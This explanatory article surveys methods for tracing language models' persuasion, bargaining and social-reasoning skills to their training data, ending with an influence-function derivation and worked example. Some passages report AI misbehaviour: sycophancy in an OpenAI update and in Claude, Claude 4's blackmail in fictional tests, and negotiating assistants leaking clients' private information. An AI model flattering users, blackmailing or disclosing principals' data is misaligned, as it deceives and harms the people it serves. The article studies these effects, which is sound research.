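# Methods for attributing a language model's social skills to specific training data

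## What it means to say a social skill came from training data

A large language model learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Training-data attribution methods estimate how much parts of that data contributed to the model's behaviour. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on facts and grammar. Social skills are the abilities a model uses to deal with people or reason about them, mainly persuasion, bargaining and social reasoning. Applying attribution methods to these skills raises extra problems, several of which concern definitions.

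Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, such as talking a friend into eating less meat. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) includes almost exactly that task, with a simulated friend, in its comparison of nine automated tests. Bargaining means reaching terms with someone who wants different ones. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026), two models negotiated a car sale. The buyer offered $40,000 for a sedan with the premium interior, and the seller was willing to accept if the deal also included an annual service plan and accessories.

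Social reasoning is working out what people believe, want, feel or will do. In psychologists' original false-belief task, described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a child watches a character put an object in one place and then sees it moved while the character is away. A child who predicts that the character will look in the first place has kept track of a belief that is no longer true. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, use "social reasoning" in a more strategic sense, for reasoning about another party's preferences, incentives and likely behaviour in order to choose an effective move. This sense covers much of bargaining.

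### Ability and propensity

A model can have an ability and seldom use it. Propensity is how often a model does something unasked, and many scores mix this with how well the model can do it. In one test, Dementaviciute and colleagues asked models to convince another model of a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs instead of arguing for it. In the paragraphs where it argued as told, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models tested, so its low compliance is weak evidence of how well it can persuade. The researchers therefore distinguish the ability to persuade when trying, the willingness to try when asked, and the tendency to persuade without being asked.

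Training data can change the last of these on its own. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about a thousand truthful arguments about harmless topics. They then gave it conversations with simulated users, without instructing it to persuade anyone. On conspiracy claims, the share of replies that tried to persuade the user rose from 23% to 59%. The team counted attempts with a modified version of a test that Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025) had designed for that purpose in *It's the Thought that Counts*. Training on the arguments therefore made the model argue more often, but the experiment did not test whether it argued any better.

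Bargaining scores have the same ambiguity. Hua and colleagues found that friendly, helpful assistants may reveal their client's private information unprompted and give way at the first resistance. After they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on negotiation, 78% of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, up from 3%. A model that learned only to open below its target would probably get better prices. Anyone tracing "bargaining skill" to data needs to know how much of the gain comes from habits like this.

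### Training stages and the data in each

Most developers do not publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe each stage of training in *Olmo 3*, which covers a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They count text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.

| Stage | Data in Olmo 3 | What training does with it |
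|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including web pages, academic papers and code | The model learns to predict general text |
| Midtraining | 100 billion selected tokens, strong in mathematics, code and question answering | The same prediction task, on higher-quality text |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | The model learns to use much longer inputs |
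| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses, some with written-out reasoning | The model imitates the responses |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse responses | The better kind of response becomes more likely |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, with a way of scoring answers | High-scoring behaviour becomes more likely |

The last three stages together are post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant or a specialist. The stages are not fully distinct. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for later stages, so a skill that first appears in the finished assistant may have begun several stages earlier.

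Unlike the other training methods, reinforcement learning need not supply any text for the model to copy. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their sellers with generated scenarios, two fixed buyer models and a scoring formula, and used no human negotiations as examples. A seller that closed a deal scored between 0 and 1, depending on how good the terms were for it. A seller that failed to close scored −0.3, and there were small deductions for malformed turns and for dragging out the talks. If such a seller improves, the "training data" responsible consists of the scenarios, the buyer models and the formula, and the seller learns from text it wrote itself. A formula for persuasion is harder to write, so a reward model can be used instead. This is a second model trained to predict, for example, how far a reply will change someone's opinion.

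Attribution is harder when a learner's behaviour shapes the data it meets later, which is the case *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with. Researchers can remove one document from a fixed collection and leave the rest unchanged, but removing one of this learner's experiences also changes the later ones. For example, a seller that never met a stubborn buyer early on would make different offers afterwards and get different replies.

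### The comparison behind a causal claim

To say that some data caused a skill is to compare two models, at least one of which may never have existed. Let D be all the training data, S the part of interest, and the observable a single number computed from the model, such as its score on a test of social reasoning. The retraining effect of S is then:

observable of a model trained on D − observable of a model trained on D without S

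If the first model scores 80 and the second 74, the retraining effect of S is 6 points. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) reverse the sign of this difference because they measure an error, where lower is better. When S is a single example, the difference is its leave-one-out effect. Removing a defined part of the data and retraining is called an ablation. For example, in *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contain a given grammatical construction.

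Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, count any measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data as a causal effect, even if the data is not the only cause and the behaviour does not disappear. This definition is sensible, but people often report such an effect in words that claim more, and they tend to confuse four different claims.

The claim that a social skill came from a subset S of the training data can mean different things. It can mean that S was necessary, so the model would lack the skill without it, which an ablation tests. It can also mean that S is sufficient, which can be tested by adding S to data with no comparable material and checking whether the model gains the skill. Neither implies the other. A weaker claim is that S contributed, meaning that it raised the model's score by some amount given the rest of the training data. That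 amount could be quite different in another mixture.

The fourth claim is that S elicited an ability the model already had, rather than teaching it a new one. Whether this is true depends on what the model could do before it was trained on S. A common check is to let the earlier model try the same problem many times. If it succeeds in one attempt out of fifty, and in forty out of fifty after training, the training has made a rare success reliable. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews evidence of this pattern in mathematical and other reasoning, where models do much better on the first try after reinforcement learning, but the versions without it often catch up when allowed enough tries. It also reviews evidence that elicitation is not the full explanation. In one experiment, reinforcement learning taught models to combine two functions they had learned separately and had never seen combined.

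Qu proposes that the answer depends on two properties of the earlier model: whether it ever produces a complete solution, and whether it can carry out the individual steps. If both hold, reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what the model can already do. If the model can carry out the steps but almost never combines them, it may learn to do so, provided it occasionally succeeds and those successes can be rewarded. If it can't carry out the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's tests on small models, some that could perform every step still failed to improve because they never produced a full solution. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports similar results. Reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included a limited amount of difficult material, adding over 22 percentage points on harder problems. It added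 little when pretraining had already covered such problems well.

None of those experiments concerns a social skill, and the many-attempts check is harder to apply to one. A sum has a right answer, but a negotiation may go well because the buyer happened to be generous, so the best of a hundred attempts overstates what the seller can do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of a different kind, on persuasion. In its experiments, which had 76,977 participants, post-training raised the persuasiveness of models by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model was already capable of whatever improvement prompting produced. The larger gain from post-training could be elicitation, teaching or a mixture.

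### Redundancy and shared credit

Ablations can miss a corpus's effect when another corpus teaches the same skill. Suppose that corpora A and B each suffice to raise a score on a social-reasoning test from 50 to 80, and that having both adds nothing further. Removing either one leaves the score at 80 because the other is still there, while removing both lowers it to 50. Someone who only removed one corpus at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

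*Integrated Influence* (2025) distinguishes between unique and shared information. Leaving out one example removes only the information that no other example contains. Adding up the effects of single removals does not help, since in this example each effect is zero but the combined effect is 30. Heo and colleagues point out that the opposite error occurs when adding data. Two near-duplicates each look valuable alone, so summing their values counts the same benefit twice.

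The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the credit. It is the average gain from adding a piece of data, across every order in which the pieces could be added. If A and B each add 30 points when added first and none when added second, each gets (30 + 0) / 2 = 15 points. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed it for training data because it is the only rule, up to a constant factor, that meets three conditions. Data that never changes the score gets nothing, two pieces that always make the same difference get equal value, and when an overall score is the sum of several scores, a piece's overall value is the sum of its values for each score.

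The rule is fair in that sense, but it discards information about cause. Compare the example with a second one, in which the two corpora are useful only together:

| Added to the rest of the data | A and B overlap | A and B need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| A only | 80 | 50 |
| B only | 80 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |
| Loss from removing A | 0 | 30 |
| Shapley share of A | 15 | 15 |

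A gets 15 points in both columns, although it is sufficient but not necessary in the first and necessary but not sufficient in the second. The second column is roughly what elicitation looks like, with A as the pretraining text that gives the model the ability and B as the later examples that bring it out. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of compute. Ten corpora have 1,024 possible combinations, and each requires training a separate model, so researchers usually estimate the average from a sample of orders.

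Social skills are probably closer to the first column than most facts are. An obscure date may appear on only three web pages, but people bargain, flatter, misjudge one another and change each other's minds in novels, forum threads, emails and interview transcripts, so a model trained without the novels can still learn from the rest. Models can sometimes learn grammar after this kind of removal too. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Misra and Mahowald, who deleted phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus and found that models still handled them, thanks to related constructions elsewhere. If removing one genre has no measurable effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the genre taught nothing.

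Text that isn't about people may also contribute to a social skill. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the internals of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as it solved false-belief tasks. They found components that track any mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world, and their comparison tasks included outdated photographs. They don't rule out that the model also does something specific to beliefs. They did not study the training data, but if the mechanism is that general, text about old maps or stale records could have helped build it, and an ablation limited to "social" documents would miss that text's contribution.

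Redundancy also makes the relevant documents harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion parameters and tested whether attribution methods could identify the documents responsible. When each fact appeared in only one document, a method called TRAK recovered about 90% of those documents. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, it recovered under 10%. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

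### Units, replacements and random seeds

S can be a document, a topic, a whole corpus or a training stage, and the choice affects what a result can mean. Single documents are the most precise unit, but their scores are the noisiest. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) judged document scores too noisy to show which regions of the data support which abilities in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, so they averaged the scores within each of 576 combinations of topic and format, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. In one medical study, Ghorbani and Zou used whole sources as the unit and valued the patient records of 22 health centres. When Hackenburg and colleagues credit post-training with a gain in persuasion, the unit is a training stage. Larger units tend to have larger and more easily measured effects, but they also tend to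 differ from each other in more ways. Forum pages about social life differ from technical manuals in length, tone and vocabulary as well as in social content, and any of these differences could explain the pages' effect.

Experimenters must also decide whether to replace S, and with what. If they delete all the novels and train on less text, the new model may be worse at everything. If they replace the novels with manuals, they measure the effect of novels relative to manuals. Nadkarni and colleagues treat the replacement as part of the experimental design, so an experimenter can swap one document for another or change only a few words in it. To study gender bias, they switched the pronouns in documents that mention certain professions and repeated that portion of pretraining, so the two versions differed in little else. A comparable test for social reasoning might keep every scene in a novel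 but summarise the dialogue. That would separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of fiction, which deleting the book cannot do.

The result of a training run also depends on chance, because training starts from random parameters and takes the data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the result of one run as an expected value plus noise, which makes the retraining effect the difference between two expected values. The noise makes the effects of small units hard to measure. To measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a training set of 1,024, *LoRIF* (2026) uses 2,550 training runs of GPT2-small, a very small model by current standards. Each of 50 seeds gets one run on the full set and 50 runs that each lack one example. Runs with the same seed share their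 starting parameters and data order, which removes some of the noise. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) finds real single-example effects even without this pairing, in a small network trained on a table of data about concrete. The correlation between predicted and actual effects reached nearly 90%, but only as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. Nobody can repeat the pretraining of a large model hundreds of times, so at that scale researchers have to work with bigger units or with estimates.

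Researchers use four methods. Influence functions estimate how a trained model's behaviour would change if a training example counted slightly more or less, based on how that example would shift the model's parameters. In controlled pretraining, researchers retrain models with chosen data removed or added, which measures the retraining effect directly. In synthetic-data interventions, they add documents that a model has written to their specification, to test whether such text is enough to shift a skill. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning experiments start from a pretrained model and measure what further examples or scores add, so elicitation is always a possible explanation of the gain.

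## Measuring social skills and comparing released models

Each of these methods requires a number that represents the skill. Researchers obtain it differently for persuasion, bargaining and social reasoning, and it can leave out a large part of the skill.

### Outcome measures

Persuasion researchers usually ask people how much they agree with a statement, present a model's arguments, and then ask again. A control group gets no persuasive message. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, subtracted the control group's average final opinion from the average final opinion of the people a model had tried to persuade.

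Persuasion studies need a control group because people's opinions can shift even when they haven't read a persuasive argument. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people in the US read texts on ten political questions. Those who read neutral texts moved by an average of 0.056 on the study's scale, and those who read arguments by GPT-4 moved by 0.055. Without the control group, GPT-4 would have seemed mildly persuasive. The average shift also varied by topic, from 0.22 on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico to only 0.02 on whether social networks make people stupid.

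A change of opinion need not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with a model had sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions, but it found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. Survey experiments also guarantee that participants see the argument, which may not happen in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot had to bring up universal basic income naturally before it could try to influence users' views on it. Even after the researchers changed the platform to make this more likely, 40% of the users in the treatment group never encountered the topic.

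For bargaining, Tabacof and Joglekar measure where a contract falls between the worst and the best that a party could get:

normalised utility = (value of the contract − value of the worst) / (value of the best − value of the worst)

If a seller's worst possible contract is worth 20 and the best 120, one worth 80 scores 0.6. This common scale lets researchers average across scenarios, but they still have to decide how to score failed talks. The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, is highest for a seller who accepts anything. Averaging utility over completed deals ignores failed talks, so it favors a seller who agrees only to good terms. Suppose one seller closes 90 of 100 negotiations at an average utility of 0.5, and a tougher one closes 60 at 0.7. The tougher seller looks better if only completed deals count. If each failure scores −0.3, as in Tabacof and Joglekar's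 experiments, the first seller averages 0.42 and the tougher one 0.30.

A seller can raise its own utility by getting a higher price from the buyer or by finding a trade that benefits both sides, such as a lower price in return for a service plan. The seller's utility alone doesn't distinguish between these, so Tabacof and Joglekar also report joint welfare, the sum of the two parties' utilities. Measured improvement can also depend on the opponent. One of their smallest sellers improved mainly against a buyer from the same model family as the buyers it had trained with.

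Social reasoning is easier to score because the tests have right answers. SocialIQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as what someone who has just spilled a meal on the floor will want to do next. Each question has three options, so guessing gets a third right. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning about false beliefs with 192 short passages from earlier work. In one, Ed puts his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. The passage ends with "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the model's answer is the location to which it assigns the higher probability as the next word.

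There are twelve such stories, each in sixteen versions. The versions differ in whether Ed sees the move, how the last sentence begins, and which of the two places the text mentions first. The true-belief versions, in which Ed sees the move, are essential because a model that always chose the original location would get every false-belief version right without tracking anyone's beliefs, but would get every true-belief version wrong. Neither test measures whether a model uses such inferences when it talks to someone.

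A cheaper way to score open-ended text is to have another model judge it. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tested one judge on human debates with labels marking the replies that changed someone's view, and the judge distinguished those replies from the rest well. This is good evidence that the judge works on human debates, but weaker evidence that it works on text from models, particularly models whose training rewarded them for pleasing a judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), researchers added persuasive language to wrong answers to mathematics problems, and all 14 judges they tested frequently gave inflated scores. Those errors can be detected because the problems have known answers, but the only way to check a judge of persuasion is to measure real people, which is the expense that judges are meant to avoid.

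### Observables that influence functions can use

An ablation can use any of these measures, because researchers apply the same test to both models. Influence functions, however, need a differentiable measure, one that changes smoothly with the model's parameters at a rate researchers can calculate. Accuracy isn't differentiable, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every answer the same and occasionally changes one.

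Probabilities can serve as a substitute measure. Trott and colleagues subtract the log probability of the final location from that of the original one. If a model gives the original location, "hall", a probability of 6% and the final location, "study", 2%, the result is ln(0.06/0.02), or about 1.1. A small change in the parameters changes this number even if the model's answer is still "hall". The substitute is also close to the original measure, because it is positive when the model's answer is the original location and negative when it is the final one.

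Persuasion has no such close substitute, because it is measured by the change in a listener's opinion. Researchers can differentiate the probabilities of a model's words with respect to its parameters, but they cannot differentiate through the listener's reaction. In principle, they could still differentiate the average opinion change, which is the sum, over every text the model might write, of the text's probability times the change it causes, because the probabilities are differentiable. They would then have to measure the effects of a great many texts on people, and the estimate would still be very noisy. Instead, they use the likelihood of a chosen answer, such as an argument that has already proved persuasive, or replace the listener's reaction with a reward model's score.

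Both substitutes change what the researchers are tracing. Documents that make an argument for DC statehood more likely may have taught the model facts about Washington and little about how to argue. Comparing the likelihoods of a strong and a weak argument for the same claim would reduce this problem, because both arguments depend on the same facts. Dalmiere and colleagues built such pairs from measured opinion changes, but used them for training, not attribution. A reward model can overrate a style, as a judge can, so documents could get credit for teaching that style. In bargaining, the result also depends on the other party's replies, so a researcher would probably have to trace the likelihood of a single move, such as a particular counter-offer.

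### How many participants a study needs

Measuring a model's effect on real listeners requires many participants. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the average opinion change from 0.103 to 0.178. The standard deviation was about 0.25, so d was 0.30.

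With n people in each group, the standard error of d is roughly √(2/n). A study has 80% power if it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires the effect to be about 2.8 standard errors in size. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

n ≈ 16/d² per group

Detecting an effect of 0.30 therefore takes about 180 people per group, and detecting one of 0.10 takes 1,600. Dalmiere and colleagues had 156 to 176 people in each group, about enough for the effect they found but not for much smaller ones. They also tested a further stage of training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, which added a statistically insignificant 0.03. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so the extra stage could have made the model considerably more persuasive or somewhat less so.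 The researchers note that the lack of a significant difference does not establish that the two models are equally persuasive.

Tracing persuasion by ablation therefore requires many participants. Suppose researchers remove ten kinds of text one at a time, and each removal lowers persuasiveness by 0.10. Testing the ten resulting models and the original would take 11 × 1,600 = 17,600 people. Redundancy in the training data would probably make many of the effects smaller than 0.10. However many people take part, the difference between two models might not reappear in a second training run with a different seed.

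### Comparing released models

To avoid the cost of training, researchers can test existing models and look for patterns. The most detailed such study of social reasoning is *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, by Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026). They gave the same 192 passages to 17 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with up to 70 billion parameters. They then used Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a correct answer varied with model size, post-training and passage type.

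Larger models did better overall. Each additional billion parameters raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05, so ten billion more would take a model from 50% to about 62%. However, this average combines two opposite trends. Size helped with false beliefs and hurt with true ones, and the wording of the last sentence mattered a great deal. Four sizes of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, had these accuracies at the end of pretraining:

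| Passage | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

When the question used "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model answered almost perfectly on false beliefs but got just 19% right when the character had watched the object move. Testing only false beliefs would therefore have suggested that it had nearly mastered the task. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model learned an association from ordinary English. People tend to write "Ed thinks" when Ed may be wrong and "Ed knows" when he is right, so the word "thinks" alone may make a model favour the object's old location.

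They tested part of this explanation on the 7-billion-parameter assistant version of OLMo 2. They computed the average difference between the model's internal activity on passages with "thinks" and on matching passages without it. Adding this difference while the model read false-belief passages without "thinks" raised its accuracy, and subtracting it lowered it. The effects were reversed on true-belief passages without "thinks". This is causal evidence about what happens inside the model, but not about which documents produced the association. The researchers say that getting causal evidence about the documents would require pretraining models on carefully selected text.

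Trott and colleagues found the same bias towards false beliefs after "thinks" in people, and its size was within the range they measured in models. They take this as evidence that patterns in language could be enough to produce the bias. But the main effect, the response to whether the character had seen the move, was much stronger in people than in any of the 41 models. People also got 83% of passages right, against 74.5% for the best models. Only 14 of the models showed a statistically reliable response to what the character knew.

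Trott and colleagues also tried to explain the models' accuracies from their number of parameters, the number of tokens in their training data and whether they had post-training to follow instructions. Together these accounted for 44% of the variation. Only the number of parameters had a significant effect, with a tenfold increase adding about 8 percentage points. The analysis can't rule out an effect of training data, because the 41 models come from only five families, whose members usually share much of their data, and it included how much text each model had seen but not what the text contained.

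The evidence on post-training is mixed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did somewhat better overall and depended less on the word "thinks". Models trained to reason step by step also did better overall, but the wording affected them more. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which used three other tests, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than non-reasoning counterparts such as DeepSeek-V3. Limiting the length of their reasoning improved their scores.

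All these comparisons are confounded because released models differ in data, size and post-training at once. If a developer's larger models were also trained on more fiction, a regression on size will attribute the effect of the fiction to the number of parameters. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give each model family its own baseline, but this does not separate factors that vary together within a family. In Tabacof and Joglekar's negotiation study, for example, the two smaller Gemma 4 models have a different architecture from the two larger ones, and about half of the apparent benefit of size appears between these two pairs. Models labelled "instruct" also differ in their post-training. K2-V2's had only supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3's also had preference tuning, and those of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 had reinforcement learning as well. With closed models, researchers often don't know the size or the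 amount of data, and cannot check whether the test questions were in the training data.

### Following one model through training

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, removes several of these confounds, because within a single run the architecture and size stay the same and only the amount of training changes. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 50 pretraining checkpoints of each size of OLMo 2. They compared the 7-billion-parameter model's progress on false beliefs and on BLiMP, a test of 67 grammatical phenomena. The model passed 80% on grammar within 25 billion tokens and stayed above that level. It took at least 300 billion tokens to do better than chance on the belief passages, and its scores kept fluctuating afterwards.

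The checkpoints also show that the odd response to "thinks" appeared during pretraining, so later stages cannot have created it. Midtraining made no clear difference. Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning helped the smaller models with false beliefs, while post-training made the largest model noticeably worse at true beliefs.

This narrows the source down to a stage of training, but narrowing it further is difficult. Pretraining usually mixes its sources throughout, so the training text just before a skill appears is much like the text before it. A model that first beats chance at 300 billion tokens may be relying on everything it has been trained on up to then. Belief reasoning also appears later than grammar, but this order is equally consistent with belief reasoning depending on grammar and with it simply being harder to learn.

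### Matching a model's words to its training text

Some tools search the training data directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares a reply by an Olmo model with all of the model's training text, which for the largest OLMo 2 model is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool first finds the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word in the data. It keeps the most distinctive, favouring long passages with rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average reply because the tool uses a prebuilt index, which sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows it.

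Liu and colleagues chose matching partly because they thought influence functions would take too much computation at this scale. They warn users against interpreting the retrieved documents as causes of the reply. A matching document may be one of thousands with the same phrase, and the model might have written that phrase without training on any of them. A model can also learn something from a document that shares no wording with the reply.

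The second problem is especially serious for social skills. If a seller accepts a low price in exchange for a service plan, the seller's phrases will match any number of emails and sales pages. The move is good because of its timing and what the seller gets in return, neither of which appears in the wording. Matching is much better at detecting copying. If a test passage appears word for word in the training data, a correct answer to it may only reflect memory. Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked for such leaks in the data of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 by checking web indexes and the component datasets, and found none.

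### Developers' accounts of sycophancy

Developers can see their own training data and reward signals, so they can investigate causes that outsiders cannot. Their most detailed accounts of a social behaviour are about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Sycophancy is a propensity rather than a skill, but tracing it to training data raises similar problems.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several alterations that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the alterations weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that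 users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable replies. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the results of its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good.

This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, testing each change separately would have missed the problem. But OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

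OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a more thorough investigation of a habit that was much easier to measure. It traces its models' growing fondness for mentioning goblins to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other replies. OpenAI then compared replies to the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for this personality tended to favour replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin". During training, the habit grew by almost the same proportion in replies with and without the personality. This evidence is stronger because it connects a particular reward to the behaviour and follows the behaviour as it spreads. However, the investigation depended on being able to search for a word, which isn't possible when a model becomes better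 at persuading or bargaining.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy, and found it in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. The company created synthetic training scenarios based on the kinds of pressure that tended to make Claude give in, such as users criticising its first assessment. In a later test based on difficult real conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell on other subjects, perhaps because the training generalised or because something else in the new model was responsible. Anthropic says it cannot say whether the new data caused the improvement, because it has no version of the model trained without that data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did run training experiments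 in *Teaching Claude Why*, to choose between three explanations for Claude 4's blackmail in fictional test scenarios. They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible.

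## How influence functions estimate the effect of training documents

Influence functions can estimate how a model would differ if it had been trained without certain data, using only the finished model and its training data. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters, θ, that make the average loss on the training data as small as possible. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts an example z. Suppose that z gets a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimises:

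average loss over all n examples + ε × L(z, θ)

Setting ε to zero gives ordinary training, and setting it to −1/n has the same effect as removing z, because it cancels z's share of the average. Influence functions estimate how the best θ changes as ε moves away from zero.

The gradient of a loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the minimum of the average loss, the gradient is zero. Extra weight on z adds ε∇L(z) to it, where ∇L(z) is the gradient of z's own loss. The parameters then have to move until the total gradient is zero again.

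How far they move depends on the curvature of the average loss, which is how quickly its slopes change as the parameters change. The Hessian, H, is a table of these rates with a row and a column for every parameter. Moving the parameters by Δθ changes the slopes by about H × Δθ, so the balance returns when:

H × Δθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, which gives Δθ = −ε × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, is the equivalent of dividing by the curvature. For a removal, ε is −1/n. The last step is to multiply each parameter's move by the slope of the observable, φ, for that parameter, and to add up the results. Sindlinger and colleagues give a full derivation, which ends in:

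change in φ from removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇φᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

From right to left, ∇L(z) is the push on the parameters from removing z from the training data. H⁻¹ converts this push into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss surface is flat and small where it curves sharply. ∇φ converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour. Researchers usually drop the factor 1/n because it is the same for every example.

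The query is the text whose likelihood researchers are tracing. Sindlinger and colleagues use the query's loss as the observable, so a positive score means that removing training example z would raise the loss, and z therefore helped the model produce the query. Koh and Liang's original formula has the opposite sign because it describes adding weight to z. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) also describes adding an example, but its observable is the query's log probability, which is the negative of the loss, so a positive score again means that the example helped.

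### A worked example

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model has a single parameter θ, and the loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ equals the mean, 4. The slope of an example's loss is θ − z, which is −6 for the example 10. The curvature is 1 for every example, so H is also 1.

predicted move of θ from removing 10 = (1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

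The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2. A query at 2 has a loss of ½(4 − 2)² = 2, and the slope of that loss is also 2.

predicted change in the query's loss = (1/4) × 2 × 1 × (−6) = −3

With θ at 2 the query's loss is zero, so the true change is −2. The sign is negative because 10 was making the model worse on this query. The same calculation for all four examples gives:

| Example removed | Predicted move of θ | True move | Predicted change in query's loss | True change |
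|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |

The predictions are wrong because the formula is a first-order approximation, so it extrapolates linearly from the starting point. The 10 pulls θ upwards and also supplies a quarter of the curvature that resists changes in θ, but the formula removes only the pull. Removing its curvature too would leave 0.75 and give the correct move of −1.5/0.75 = −2. The formula also uses the query's initial slope of 2 for the whole move, although the slope falls to zero as θ approaches 2. It therefore predicts a final loss of −1, which is impossible for a squared loss.

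However, the predicted order is correct, and researchers mostly use influence scores to rank documents. The ranking also shows that the most helpful example is not always the one most similar to the query. For a query at 2, the training example 1 helps more than the training example 2 because it is further from θ and so shifts θ more.

In this model, the predicted change in θ is too small by a fraction 1/n, which is 25% with four examples and negligible with a million. Removing a tenth of the data would make the prediction 10% too small, regardless of the total number of examples. For single documents in a large corpus, the more serious errors come from the assumptions behind the derivation.

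### Assumptions that neural networks break

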